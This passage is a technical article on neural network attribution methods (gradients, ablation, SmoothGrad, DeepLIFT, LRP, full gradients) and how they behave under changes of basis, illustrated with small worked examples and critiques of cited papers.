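# Gradients, finite differences and the choice of basis in neural network attribution

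## Background: sensitivity, attribution and coordinates

A neural network computes one list of numbers from another. The input might be the pixel values of a photograph, and the output a score for each kind of object the photograph could show. Attribution methods calculate how much each input, or each feature inside the network, contributed to one of the output numbers. People use them to debug models and, in medicine, to check that a prediction rests on the right part of an image.

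Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods over the last decade, and the methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace many such problems to mathematical choices that users rarely see. Two choices matter for what follows: whether a method measures the effect of an infinitely small change or a finite one, and which coordinates it uses to describe the network.

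### A network as a chain of functions

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write a network as

f(x) = Wᵐ φ(Wᵐ⁻¹ φ(… φ(W¹x + b¹) …) + bᵐ⁻¹) + bᵐ.

The first layer multiplies the input x by a matrix of weights W¹, adds a vector b¹, and applies a fixed nonlinear function φ to each resulting number. Each later layer does the same to the previous layer's output. A common choice of φ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A layer's activation vector is the list of numbers it produces for one input.

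An activation vector is a point in a vector space, and its coordinates depend on the basis, the set of directions used to describe it. For example, a point might have coordinates (x₁, x₂) = (1, −1). If we instead record the difference u = x₁ − x₂ and the sum v = x₁ + x₂, the same point has coordinates (u, v) = (2, 0). This loses no information, because x₁ = (v + u)/2 and x₂ = (v − u)/2. In matrix form, this change of basis is h′ = Mh, where h = (x₁, x₂), h′ = (u, v), and M has the rows (1, −1) and (1, 1).

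### Measures of change

We can define the basic measures with the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − x₂ at the input (1, −1), where its value is 2. Hui, Abbot and Webber (2026) use this function as a test case for attribution methods in *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product*.

The gradient of f is the list of its partial derivatives, each of which gives the rate at which the output changes as one coordinate moves and the others stay fixed. For this f, the gradient is (1, −1) at every point. For a small displacement ε, it gives the first-order approximation f(x + ε) − f(x) ≈ ∇f(x) · ε, where the dot product is the sum of each partial derivative times the matching displacement. The dot product of the gradient with a chosen direction is the directional derivative, the rate of change along that direction. It is 1 along (1, 0) and 0 along (1, 1), where the two coordinates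 rise together and their effects cancel.

A function with several outputs has one gradient per output, and its Jacobian is the matrix whose rows are those gradients. The Jacobian of the map from (x₁, x₂) to (u, v) is the matrix M above. When functions are composed, the Jacobian of the result is the product of their Jacobians. This is the chain rule, which backpropagation uses to compute a gradient through many layers.

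A finite difference is how much the output changes when an input changes by a definite amount. Raising x₁ from 1 to 4 changes the output from 2 to 5, a finite difference of 3. Ablation is a finite difference in which one replaces a feature's value with a reference value, usually zero or a mean. Setting either x₁ or x₂ to zero lowers the output from 2 to 1, so each ablation has an effect of 1. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) did this to image classifiers by covering parts of an image and observing how the output changed.

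Ablation is direct but slow, since every feature requires a separate run of the network. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, mention cases that took hours for one image. A single backward pass gives the gradient for all features at once, and the time this saves is a large part of why people want to use gradients in place of ablations.

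### Sensitivity and attribution

Sensitivity is how much an output changes when an input or activation changes. Attribution divides the output, or a change in it, among features. The two are easy to confuse because both produce one number per feature and both are often computed from a gradient.

The saliency map measures sensitivity. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a linear score, where the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance. A deep network isn't linear, so they approximated its class score near the given image with a first-order Taylor expansion, whose weights are the score's gradient. The map shows the absolute value of that gradient at each pixel or, for a colour image, the largest absolute value across the colour channels. They interpreted it as showing which pixels need the least change to affect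 the score the most.

Gradient times input, by contrast, is an attribution. It multiplies each partial derivative by the value of the coordinate. For f at (1, −1), this gives 1 × 1 = 1 for the first feature and (−1) × (−1) = 1 for the second, which sum to the output of 2. The saliency map is also (1, 1) at this input. At (3, −1), the saliency map is still (1, 1), but gradient times input is (3, 1).

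Sensitivity and attribution can also rank features in opposite orders. Ancona and colleagues imagine a model of total capital after ten years, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. An extra dollar adds $10 to the total if it goes into the second investment but only $1.05 if it goes into the first. Yet with $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first contributes $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second only $10,000 (the paper misprints this last figure as $1,000). Sensitivity is the measure to use when deciding where to put the next dollar, and attribution when explaining where the total came from.

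Two papers use "local" and "global" in opposite senses. Ancona and colleagues call the coefficients 1.05 and 10 a "local" attribution and their products with the input a "global" one. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls the coefficients of a linear model global, because they are the same for every input, and the products local.

Sensitivity can be zero even when an output needs explaining. *Towards Explaining Anomalies* (2018) considers models that score how unusual a data point is. The score can reach a local peak between two clusters of ordinary data. The gradient is zero at that peak, so sensitivity analysis gives zero importance to the variables that make the point an outlier. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) distinguishes between explaining a local variation of the function and explaining why the function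 reached its value rather than zero.

An attribution needs a baseline, a reference point from which to measure each feature's contribution. Gradient times input implicitly uses the zero vector. If the baseline for f is (1, 0) instead, the first feature hasn't changed and receives an attribution of 0, while the second has changed by −1 and receives 1. The attributions add up to f(1, −1) − f(1, 0) = 1. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, compare using a baseline to assigning blame, where people implicitly imagine the cause being absent. For images, they suggest an all-black picture. Sarpong and Commey list other candidates, including the population mean, a draw from the training data and a blurred copy of the image.

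Hui and colleagues object to attributions of this sort. If the shares (1, 1) are read as a direction, f doesn't change at all along it, so a scientist who nudged the input that way would achieve nothing. They accept that each coordinate contributes 1 to the total, but argue that this doesn't help someone who wants to influence the outcome. That seems right for forecasting, where Hui and colleagues want to find the ocean pattern that drives a prediction. The objection is a reason not to use the shares to choose an intervention, but it doesn't make the shares wrong.

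### Input, hidden layer, weights

There are three places in which one can re-describe a network, and the consequences differ.

Changing the input coordinates from x₁ and x₂ to u and v turns the function x₁ − x₂ into u. Its gradient is then (1, 0) and gradient times input gives (2, 0), so u gets all the credit that x₁ and x₂ shared before. This isn't obviously a fault, because the difference of two quantities is a different feature from either of them, and people usually have a reason for using particular input features, such as pixels or words.

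Nobody chose the features inside the network one by one. Suppose a layer's activation vector h passes linearly into the next layer. A function-preserving rewrite changes the earlier weights so that the layer produces h′ = Mh, where M is an invertible matrix, and multiplies the next layer's weights by M⁻¹. The network's output stays the same for every input. A nonlinear step between the layers restricts the choice of M. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) sets out the restrictions for transformers, the architecture of most language models, which rescale their running activation vector before each block. If the model uses RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, M can be any orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection). LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, so M must also leave the direction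 of that mean unchanged.

Some rewrites of a network preserve its function but not its architecture. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) describes one that multiplies a transformer's running vector by a different positive number at each depth. The outputs stay the same, but the rewritten network needs a multiplier, which an ordinary transformer lacks, on the path that carries the vector past each block.

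The weights add further freedom, because different weights can compute the same function without changing the layer being studied. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) gives an example from attention heads, the components that move information between words in a transformer. A head's attention scores depend on its query weights and key weights only through their product. Multiplying the query weights by c and the key weights by 1/c therefore leaves every output unchanged, but it divides the gradient with respect to the query weights by c and multiplies the gradient with respect to the key weights by c.

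A network with one hidden unit h = w(x₁ − x₂) and output kh is small enough to check by hand. Both settings of w and k below make the output x₁ − x₂.

| At the input (1, −1) | w = 1, k = 1 | w = 2, k = ½ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient with respect to the input | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Hidden activation h | 2 | 4 |
| Gradient with respect to h | 1 | ½ |
| Gradient with respect to w | 2 | 1 |
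| Gradient with respect to k | 2 | 4 |
| h times its gradient | 2 | 2 |

The input gradient stays the same under a change of basis because it depends only on the outputs at the given input and its neighbours, which the change of basis doesn't affect. The chain rule gives the same result. The input gradient is the gradient with respect to h times the Jacobian of h with respect to x. A change of basis introduces a factor of M⁻¹ into the first and M into the second, and these cancel. In the table, ½ × (2, −2) = (1, −1). The gradient with respect to h changes because nothing cancels its factor of M⁻¹.

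The product in the last row stays the same because the factors 2 and ½ cancel, as Kim notes for rescalings of this kind. But a change of basis that mixes coordinates can change the shares, as happened when changing from x₁ and x₂ to u and v turned (1, 1) into (2, 0).

### Implementation invariance

Sundararajan and colleagues require attribution methods to share this property of the input gradient. Two networks are functionally equivalent if they give equal outputs for all inputs, and an attribution method satisfies implementation invariance if it always gives identical attributions for functionally equivalent networks. They argue that training may produce either of two sets of weights for the same function, depending on incidental details such as the initial values, and that these details shouldn't affect the attributions.

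Any method that uses only the network's outputs or their derivatives with respect to the input, including input ablation, satisfies implementation invariance. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP, which averages the effect of adding a feature over many combinations of the others, as satisfying it. The paper lists DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation as failing. Both work backwards from the output, layer by layer. DeepLIFT replaces the derivative of each nonlinear step with the change in that step's output between the baseline and the input, divided by the change in what enters the step.

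Sundararajan and colleagues give a pair of networks on which this goes wrong:

- ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The inner expressions differ only when x₁ is below 1, where both networks output zero, so the two networks are equivalent. For the input (3, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), the outer ReLU's input in the upper network goes from −1 to 1 while its output goes from 0 to 1. The ratio is ½, so DeepLIFT's attributions are (1.5, −0.5). In the lower network, the outer ratio is 1 and the inner ReLU on x₁ − 1 has a ratio of ⅔, which gives (2, −1). Both pairs sum to the correct total of 1 but divide it differently between the two inputs.

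The paper's explanation is that the chain rule fails for finite differences. However, the formula it gives to show this is an equality when each step has a single input, because the middle terms cancel. The problem arises with two or more inputs, where the total no longer determines each input's share. It comes from taking finite differences at each internal step and multiplying them together, not from finite differences in general, since ablating an input is also a finite difference and is invariant.

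Implementation invariance is a condition on attributions to inputs. It has no direct counterpart for hidden features, because two equivalent networks needn't have the same number of layers. Karasan proposes a narrower condition for hidden features. If someone interprets a statistic as a property of the model's function, the statistic must keep its value under every function-preserving change of basis that the architecture allows. The condition applies only when the statistic is used as evidence about what the model has learned to compute. An engineer who wants to know how a particular network will respond to a small training step still has good reason to use a gradient that depends on its current weights.

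### Two questions and the evidence on them

Gradients and finite differences always agree for x₁ − x₂ because its slope is constant, but they can disagree for a real network, whose slope varies with the input. A separate question is which measures stay the same under a change of basis.

Derivations can prove what follows from stated assumptions, such as the cancellation of M and M⁻¹ above, but they don't usually give the size of an error in a particular trained network. Axiomatic arguments start from properties that an attribution ought to have and prove which methods have them. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from the baseline to the input, owes much of its reputation to such arguments, and these are as strong as the case for the properties they start from.

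Researchers can also run two kinds of experimental check. In the first, they rewrite a network in different coordinates, confirm that its outputs are unchanged, and recompute a measure. Any difference beyond rounding error must come from the coordinates, though this can't show which coordinates are right. In the second, they ablate an activation, or patch in its value from another input, and compare the actual change in output with the change predicted from the gradient. This intervention may put the network in a state unlike any that occurred in training. Sundararajan and colleagues had already raised a similar concern about images with altered pixels.

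A privileged basis is one that the architecture or training makes special, so that features tend to line up with its axes. Studying a trained model can provide evidence of whether it has one. If it does, that is a reason to prefer those coordinates, even though the same function can be expressed in others. The finding may not carry over fully to other models.

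## Derivations: when gradients and finite differences agree

Take an input x, a baseline r, and the displacement δ = x − r between them. Moving from x back to r changes the output by a finite difference, and a Taylor expansion around x relates that difference to the gradient:

f(x) − f(r) = ∇f(x) · δ − ½ δᵀHδ + higher-order terms.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second partial derivatives of f at x. The Hessian term has a minus sign because the expansion is around x rather than r. When the baseline is zero, δ equals x, and the leading term is the sum of gradient times input over all features. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes gradient times input as a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero.

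The Hessian term combines two sources of error that the gradient at x does not include. The diagonal entries of H measure curvature in each feature, and the off-diagonal entries measure interactions, where the slope in one feature depends on the value of another.

Both errors shrink quickly as the step gets smaller. If x falls from 1 to 1 − s in f = x², the output falls by 2s − s², while the gradient predicts a fall of 2s. For s = 0.1, the gradient predicts 0.2 and the true fall is 0.19. For s = 1, which is full ablation, it predicts 2 and the true fall is 1. Halving the step halves the prediction but quarters the error, so for a smooth function the gradient is as accurate as needed if the step is small enough. But ablation doesn't allow a choice of step, because the step is always the full distance to the baseline.

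ReLU networks behave differently because they are piecewise linear. Within one piece, the Hessian is zero and the gradient gives the finite difference exactly. Once a step crosses a kink, the slope jumps, and the error usually grows in proportion to the distance beyond the kink. The Hessian at x can't be used to detect this error, since it is zero on both sides of the kink. Here are two one-variable functions, with the drop in output that the gradient predicts and the actual drop.

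| Decrease in x | 10·ReLU(x − 1) from x = 1.1: predicted | Actual | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) from x = 2: predicted | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 20 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

### Four small examples

Two more functions, each with two inputs, complete a set of four. All four functions output 1 at the given point and 0 when all inputs are zero, so there is one unit of output to explain.

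| Function | Point | Gradient | Gradient times input | Effect of ablating each input alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saturation: 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Threshold: 10·ReLU(x − 1) | 1.1 | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| Interaction: x₁x₂ | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Redundancy: min(1, x₁ + x₂) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The saturation function rises with x until x reaches 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, which correctly describes the effect of a small change but gives the only input no credit. *Is Saliency Really Captured by Gradient?* (Yasin, Hare and Marcu, 2024) reports experiments in which gradients did not reliably identify the important features.

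The threshold function has the opposite problem. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which introduced DeepLIFT in its current form, illustrates this with a ReLU that has a bias of −10. As x passes 10, gradient times input jumps from 0 to 10 while the output is still close to 0. For the function used here, the jump is at x = 1. Above that point the function is 10x − 10, but gradient times input is 10x, which omits the −10.

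Ablation gets both of these right, but only because each function has a single input. For x₁x₂, the gradient and the single ablations agree because the function is linear in each input separately. But each input gets credit for the whole output, so the credits sum to 2 when the output is 1. Adding the Hessian term, which is −1, corrects the sum. For min(1, x₁ + x₂), either input is enough to hold the output at 1, so removing one changes nothing. Shrikumar and colleagues use essentially this network to show that gradients and perturbations can fail on the same function.

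Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, explain what goes wrong in the two-input cases. They expand around the baseline instead of the input, and collect the terms into a main effect for each feature and an interaction for each group of features. When a Taylor series represents the function, these effects equal finite differences between inputs with some features at their baseline values. For two features, the interaction is

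f(x₁, x₂) − f(x₁, r₂) − f(r₁, x₂) + f(r₁, r₂).

With a zero baseline, the product has main effects of 0 and an interaction of 1. The redundant function has main effects of 1 each and an interaction of −1. It has a kink, so no single Taylor series covers it, but the finite differences still apply. Ablating one feature from the full input removes its main effect and the whole interaction, so adding up the single ablations counts the interaction twice. The Shapley value, which SHAP is based on, splits the interaction equally, so each input gets ½ in both examples. Integrated gradients give the same values.

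Images contain a lot of redundancy. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, give the example of a bicycle, which is still recognisable if any one pixel is removed but not if a wheel is. When Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares of different sizes, the resulting maps picked out the main subject only when the squares were large. An ablation result therefore depends on the patch size as well as the network, and is hard to interpret when reported without the patch size.

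### When the methods coincide

Ancona and colleagues found a formula that covers gradient times input, DeepLIFT and ε-LRP, a common version of layer-wise relevance propagation. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to an input is a sum over all paths from that input to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights and the slopes φ′(z) of its nonlinear units, where z is the number entering a unit. DeepLIFT and ε-LRP keep the sum over paths but replace each slope with a ratio. Below, z⁰ is the value of z at the baseline.

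| Method | In place of the slope | Multiplied at the end by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient times input | φ′(z) | xᵢ |
| ε-LRP | φ(z) / z | xᵢ |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale rule) | (φ(z) − φ(z⁰)) / (z − z⁰) | xᵢ − rᵢ |

Comparing the ratios shows when the methods agree:

- **ReLU units only.** ε-LRP equals gradient times input, because φ(z)/z and φ′(z) are both 1 for positive z and both 0 for negative z.
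- **No biases, and φ(0) = 0.** ε-LRP equals DeepLIFT with a zero baseline, because every z⁰ is then zero. ReLU and tanh units both qualify.
- **A linear model.** Everything agrees, including ablation to zero, and each feature receives its weight times its value.

Other papers state the ReLU result with slightly different conditions. Sarpong and Commey restrict it to networks without biases, which the proof doesn't require as long as the propagation rule lets each bias absorb its own share. *Not Just a Black Box* extends it to all piecewise-linear activations, which is too broad, because the result holds only if each linear piece lies on a line through the origin. For example, a unit that outputs z up to z = 1 and then stays at 1 has a slope of 0 at z = 2, but its ratio of output to input there is ½.

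The requirement that φ(0) = 0 also matters in practice. The sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, equals ½ at zero. At z = 0.01 its slope is about ¼, but φ(z)/z is about 50. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP failed to give meaningful attributions on networks with sigmoid units, and they suspect ratios like this one are the reason.

DeepLIFT's ratio approaches the derivative as the input approaches the baseline. Far from the baseline, it corrects many of the gradient's errors. With a zero baseline, it gives 1 for both the saturation and threshold examples and (½, ½) for the redundant one. But the public implementation that Ancona and colleagues followed uses the ordinary gradient for operations with several inputs, such as multiplication, so it still gives (1, 1) for x₁x₂. They found that DeepLIFT failed on LSTMs, recurrent networks whose gates multiply one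 activation by another.

A ReLU network with no biases satisfies the first two conditions. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that its attributions also sum to the output. Scaling the input of such a network by a positive number c scales its output by c, so f(cx) = c f(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to c and setting c = 1 gives ∇f(x) · x = f(x). More generally, if f(cx) = cᵏ f(x), the same step gives ∇f(x) · x = k f(x). This is Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions, and it explains why gradient times input was exactly twice the output for both x² and x₁x₂.

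This agreement does not extend to ablation. For example, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has no biases and outputs 1 at (2, 1), where gradient times input gives (2, −1). Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 1, and setting x₂ to zero raises it by 1, so the single ablations give (1, −1), which sums to 0. Ancona and colleagues write the effect of ablating a feature as its value times its average partial derivative as that feature alone moves from zero to its actual value. The two methods match only when this average equals the partial derivative at the actual value.

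Ancona and colleagues also define a test, Sensitivity-n. A method passes if, for every set of n features, the attributions sum to the effect of ablating the whole set together. Single ablations pass for n = 1 by construction. Ancona and colleagues claim that their methods pass for every n only if the model is linear. Their proof wrongly assumes that every nonlinear model has two features for which the effect of ablating both together differs from the sum of the effects of ablating each alone. ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) is nonlinear, yet every method they consider gives the attributions ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂), which pass for both n = 1 and n = 2. The obstacle to a single score per feature is interaction between features, not nonlinearity in general. This fits one of their results. On a shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods agreed and scored close to the maximum for almost every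 n. Their explanation is that each word contributed independently of its context.

### Smoothed gradients are finite differences in disguise

A gradient at a single point can fluctuate sharply from one input to the next. SmoothGrad deals with this by averaging the gradient over many noisy copies of the input. Let z be Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The expected result is E[∇f(x + z)], where E denotes the average over the noise. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) shows that this is the exact gradient of a different function, the blurred version f_σ(x) = E[f(x + z)]. A result called Stein's lemma then removes the gradient altogether:

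∇f_σ(x) = E[∇f(x + z)] = E[z f(x + z)] / σ² = E[z (f(x + z) − f(x))] / σ².

In one dimension, integration by parts introduces z by moving the derivative from f to the Gaussian density, whose derivative is the density times −z/σ². The last step is valid because z averages to zero. The final expression contains only finite differences, each weighted by the displacement that produced it.

LIME perturbs an input at random, records the outputs, and fits a simple model to them. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) study a version that fits a plain linear model to Gaussian perturbations a = x + z with covariance matrix Σ. They prove that the fitted slopes and the SmoothGrad average have the same expected value, Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a)). Although people usually class LIME as a perturbation method and SmoothGrad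 as a gradient method, this version of LIME gives the same answer as SmoothGrad with enough samples. The results can differ when there are few samples, and SmoothGrad converged faster in their experiments.

In the four examples, smoothing gives nonzero gradients to features that had zero gradient because the function was locally flat, but it does not guarantee that the attributions sum to the output. With σ = 1, the saturation function at x = 2 has a smoothed gradient of about 0.16, because 16% of the noisy copies land below 1, where the slope is 1. The redundant function's gradient changes from (0, 0) to about (0.24, 0.24). The threshold function's gradient falls from 10 to about 5.4, which still gives 5.9 when multiplied by the input. For x₁x₂, the smoothed gradient is still (1, 1).

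Choosing σ means choosing a step size. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), a textbook, notes that the perturbation average is an unbiased estimate of the smoothed function's gradient but a biased estimate of the original's. A larger σ makes the gradient more stable, but it is then the gradient of a blurrier function. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) states that if f changes by at most L per unit of distance, the smoothed gradient changes by at most L/σ per unit of distance. Agarwal and colleagues give half that bound, which seems to be a mistake, because for the absolute value function, where L = 1, the smoothed slope changes at a rate of about 0.8/σ at zero.

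Smoothing also gives ReLU networks a useful Hessian. The blurred function is infinitely differentiable, so *SmoothHess* (2023) uses its second derivatives to measure interactions between features, and estimates them from gradients alone. For the redundant function at (1, 1) with σ = 1, the mixed second derivative is about −0.22. Its negative sign correctly indicates redundancy, whereas the ordinary Hessian at that point is zero.

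### Completeness against weak dependence

Srinivas and Fleuret prove that some of these disagreements would survive any improvement in method. They consider piecewise-linear models, in which each region of input space has its own formula w · x + b, and ask for two properties:

- **Weak dependence.** Within one region, the saliency map depends only on that region's w and b, and not on where x lies.
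- **Completeness.** One can recover the output f(x) from the saliency map and x. In a version with a baseline, one can recover f(x) − f(r) from x, r and the maps at both points.

This notion of completeness is weaker than the usual one, which requires the attributions to sum to the difference in output. Ruling out the weaker property therefore also rules out the usual one.

The proof counts parameters. With D inputs, a region's formula has D + 1 parameters, the D weights and b. A saliency map has only D numbers. Under weak dependence the map is a function of those parameters alone, so two different formulas must share a map. Completeness would then require a single rule to return both w · x + b and w′ · x + b′ from the same map at every x in the region, which is impossible unless the formulas are identical. The gradient is a simple case, since x and x + 5 both have a gradient of 1. (Strictly,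 the counting step needs the map to vary continuously with the parameters, because one can pack two real numbers into one by interleaving their digits. No practical method does that.)

With a baseline, the argument fails if the network has no biases or if x and r lie in the same region. Otherwise every complete method must violate weak dependence. Srinivas and Fleuret find this troubling, and show that integrated gradients ranks x₂ first at (1.5, 1.5) and x₁ first at (4, 4), although the network computes 3x₁ + x₂ at both points. It is less troubling if one distinguishes sensitivity from attribution. Weak dependence is a natural requirement for a measure of sensitivity, but an attribution covers the whole change from the baseline, which is perhaps in another region, and there is no obvious reason for it to stay constant as x moves.

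Their remedy is to report more than D numbers. They treat each bias as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. The enlarged network has no biases, so Euler's theorem applies with k = 1:

f(x) = ∇ₓf · x + ∇_b f · b,

where b now lists all the biases in the network. They call the input gradient together with the separate bias terms the full gradient. It satisfies both properties. For the threshold example it gives 11 to the input and −10 to the bias, which restores the missing piece. Smooth activation functions need an additional bias for each unit, equal to whatever the unit's slope times its input leaves unexplained.

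In the saturation example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the full gradient gives 0 to the input x and 1 to the leading constant. This attribution is complete, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether x matters. The split among biases also depends on how the network is written. The function x − ReLU(x − 1) equals 1 − ReLU(1 − x) for every x, but at x = 2 its full gradient gives 1 to the bias inside the ReLU, while the inner bias in the original form gets 0. Only the total over all biases is a property of the function, because it must equal f(x) − ∇ₓf · x.

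For images, Srinivas and Fleuret collapse the full gradient into a single map, FullGrad, by taking absolute values, rescaling and adding up the layers. They acknowledge that the impossibility result applies again to this single map. When they deleted the pixels that each method they compared ranked least important in ImageNet photographs, the output changed least with FullGrad. On handwritten digits, integrated gradients did better.

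### Freezing the gates

Most current language models use smooth gates in place of ReLUs, along with normalisation and attention, so the identity ∇f(x) · x = f(x) fails for them even without biases. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, restores something like it by changing how the software computes the gradient. He treats certain factors as constants, fixed at the values they take for the input in question, x*:

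- **Normalisation.** The network divides x by a measure of its size. Golden fixes the divisor and keeps the x on top.
- **Gated activations.** The Swish function is x · sigmoid(x). Golden fixes the sigmoid factor. In SwiGLU, which multiplies a Swish output by a second linear function of x, he fixes the entire Swish output.
- **Attention.** A head takes a weighted average of information from earlier words. Golden fixes the weights and keeps the information.

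The remaining computation is linear in the input. Differentiating it gives a matrix for each input token, and Golden calls the set of matrices the detached Jacobian, J⁺. Multiplying each matrix by its token's vector and summing the results gives the model's output vector for the next token, with a relative error of around 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic. He reports this for several model families, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. The true Jacobian, which also includes the fixed factors' derivatives, doesn't reproduce the output.

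A single Swish unit shows why the true Jacobian is nevertheless the one to use for predicting a small change.

| | At x = 2 | At x = −2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output | 1.762 | −0.238 |
| Frozen slope, sigmoid(x) | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| Frozen slope times x | 1.762 | −0.238 |
| True slope | 1.091 | −0.091 |
| True slope times x | 2.182 | 0.182 |
| Actual change if x rises by 0.1 | 0.1093 | −0.0088 |
| Change predicted from the frozen slope | 0.0881 | 0.0119 |
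| Change predicted from the true slope | 0.1091 | −0.0091 |

The frozen slope gives the output exactly at both points, but it underestimates the change at x = 2 by about a fifth and gets the sign of the change wrong at x = −2. It equals ε-LRP's ratio φ(z)/z, so freezing the gate of a Swish unit is equivalent to applying ε-LRP to the unit. A ReLU's gate is either on or off, with zero slope except at the kink, so freezing it makes no difference.

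The true Jacobian and the frozen map differ even more for normalisation. Making a vector 10% longer leaves its normalised version unchanged, apart from the tiny effect of a constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. The true Jacobian correctly predicts no change, which is Euler's theorem with k = 0, while the frozen map predicts an output 10% larger.

Exact reconstruction is weak evidence because many matrices achieve it. In Llama 3.2 3B, the token vectors have 3,072 coordinates, so each token's matrix has about 9.4 million entries, but reproducing one output vector imposes only 3,072 equations on all the matrices together. The matrices also depend on which factors we choose to freeze. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), freezing either factor gives all the credit to the other. Both resulting maps reproduce the output of 1 exactly, so we can't use reconstruction accuracy to choose between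 them.

Golden says that J⁺ is valid only at the input where he computed it, and that it would be very different a short distance away. He adds that this may matter less for language models, since their inputs only take the discrete values corresponding to tokens. That is a fair defence of J⁺ as a description of one computation, but it doesn't help predict the effect of an intervention, because replacing a word is a large step and changes the attention weights and gates that J⁺ holds fixed.

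The matrices seem to contain meaningful content. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", their leading output directions correspond to words such as "bridge" and "most". Golden also took the matrix for "The Golden Gate" at an intermediate layer, applied it to the vectors of unrelated prompts and mixed the result into the model's activations. A sentence about visiting Arizona then continued with a hiking trail named after the Golden Gate Bridge. The few continuations he shows demonstrate that the matrix can push a model towards a topic, but they don't test whether it predicts how far a given change will move the output. Testing that requires running the model again with the change in place.

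## Derivations: what a change of basis does to each measure

The comparisons in the previous section all used one fixed set of coordinates. After a change of basis h′ = Mh, the output f(h) becomes f(M⁻¹h′). Its value stays the same, but many of the numbers people compute from it change.

### Transformation rules

A displacement δ moves h to h + δ, so it moves Mh to Mh + Mδ. In the new coordinates the displacement is therefore δ′ = Mδ.

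The gradient follows a different rule. Let g be the gradient in the old coordinates and g′ the gradient in the new ones. Both descriptions must give the same first-order change in output for the same displacement, so gᵀδ = g′ᵀMδ for every δ. (Here gᵀδ is the dot product of g and δ in matrix notation.) This requires g = Mᵀg′, or

g′ = M⁻ᵀg,

where M⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of M. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, derive the same rule one partial derivative at a time from the chain rule.

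If M multiplies one coordinate by 10, displacements along that coordinate become ten times as large and the partial derivative becomes a tenth as large. The two changes cancel in the product gᵀδ, as they do for any M. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (Shu, 2026) takes the opposite scaling of displacements and derivatives as an axiom. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) applies the same rule to sensitivities inside transformers and concludes that only products of the form gᵀδ are intrinsic to the network.

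A Jacobian J turns a displacement in one layer into a first-order displacement in a later one. If the later layer also gets new coordinates, through an invertible matrix N, the new Jacobian must take Mδ to NJδ. So

J′ = NJM⁻¹.

The gradient is the case where J has a single row and N = 1.

Sometimes both ends of the Jacobian have to use the same basis. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (Hong, 2026) studies maps that predict a language model's next hidden state from its current one. Multiplying the hidden state by an invertible matrix G leaves the next-token probabilities unchanged if the unembedding, the matrix that turns the hidden state into a score for each word, is multiplied on the right by G⁻¹. A prediction map F, written as a matrix, becomes GFG⁻¹. The change of basis can also change the map's squared error. For example, doubling every coordinate quadruples it.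 Hong therefore warns against reading a change in that error as a change in how well the model predicts words.

The second-order terms transform similarly. The Hessian becomes M⁻ᵀHM⁻¹, and δᵀHδ keeps its value. The gradient's error for a given displacement is therefore the same in every linear basis, so a change of basis can't improve a bad first-order estimate of a particular intervention.

A change of basis does change the split between curvature and interaction. With u = x₁ − x₂ and v = x₁ + x₂, the product x₁x₂ equals v²/4 − u²/4, which has no interaction between u and v. At (1, 1), the effects of ablating x₁ and x₂ separately added up to twice the output. Ablating u there has no effect and ablating v has an effect of 1, so these effects add up to the output. An interaction between two features may therefore come only from choosing the wrong pair of features.

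### Why a gradient isn't yet a direction

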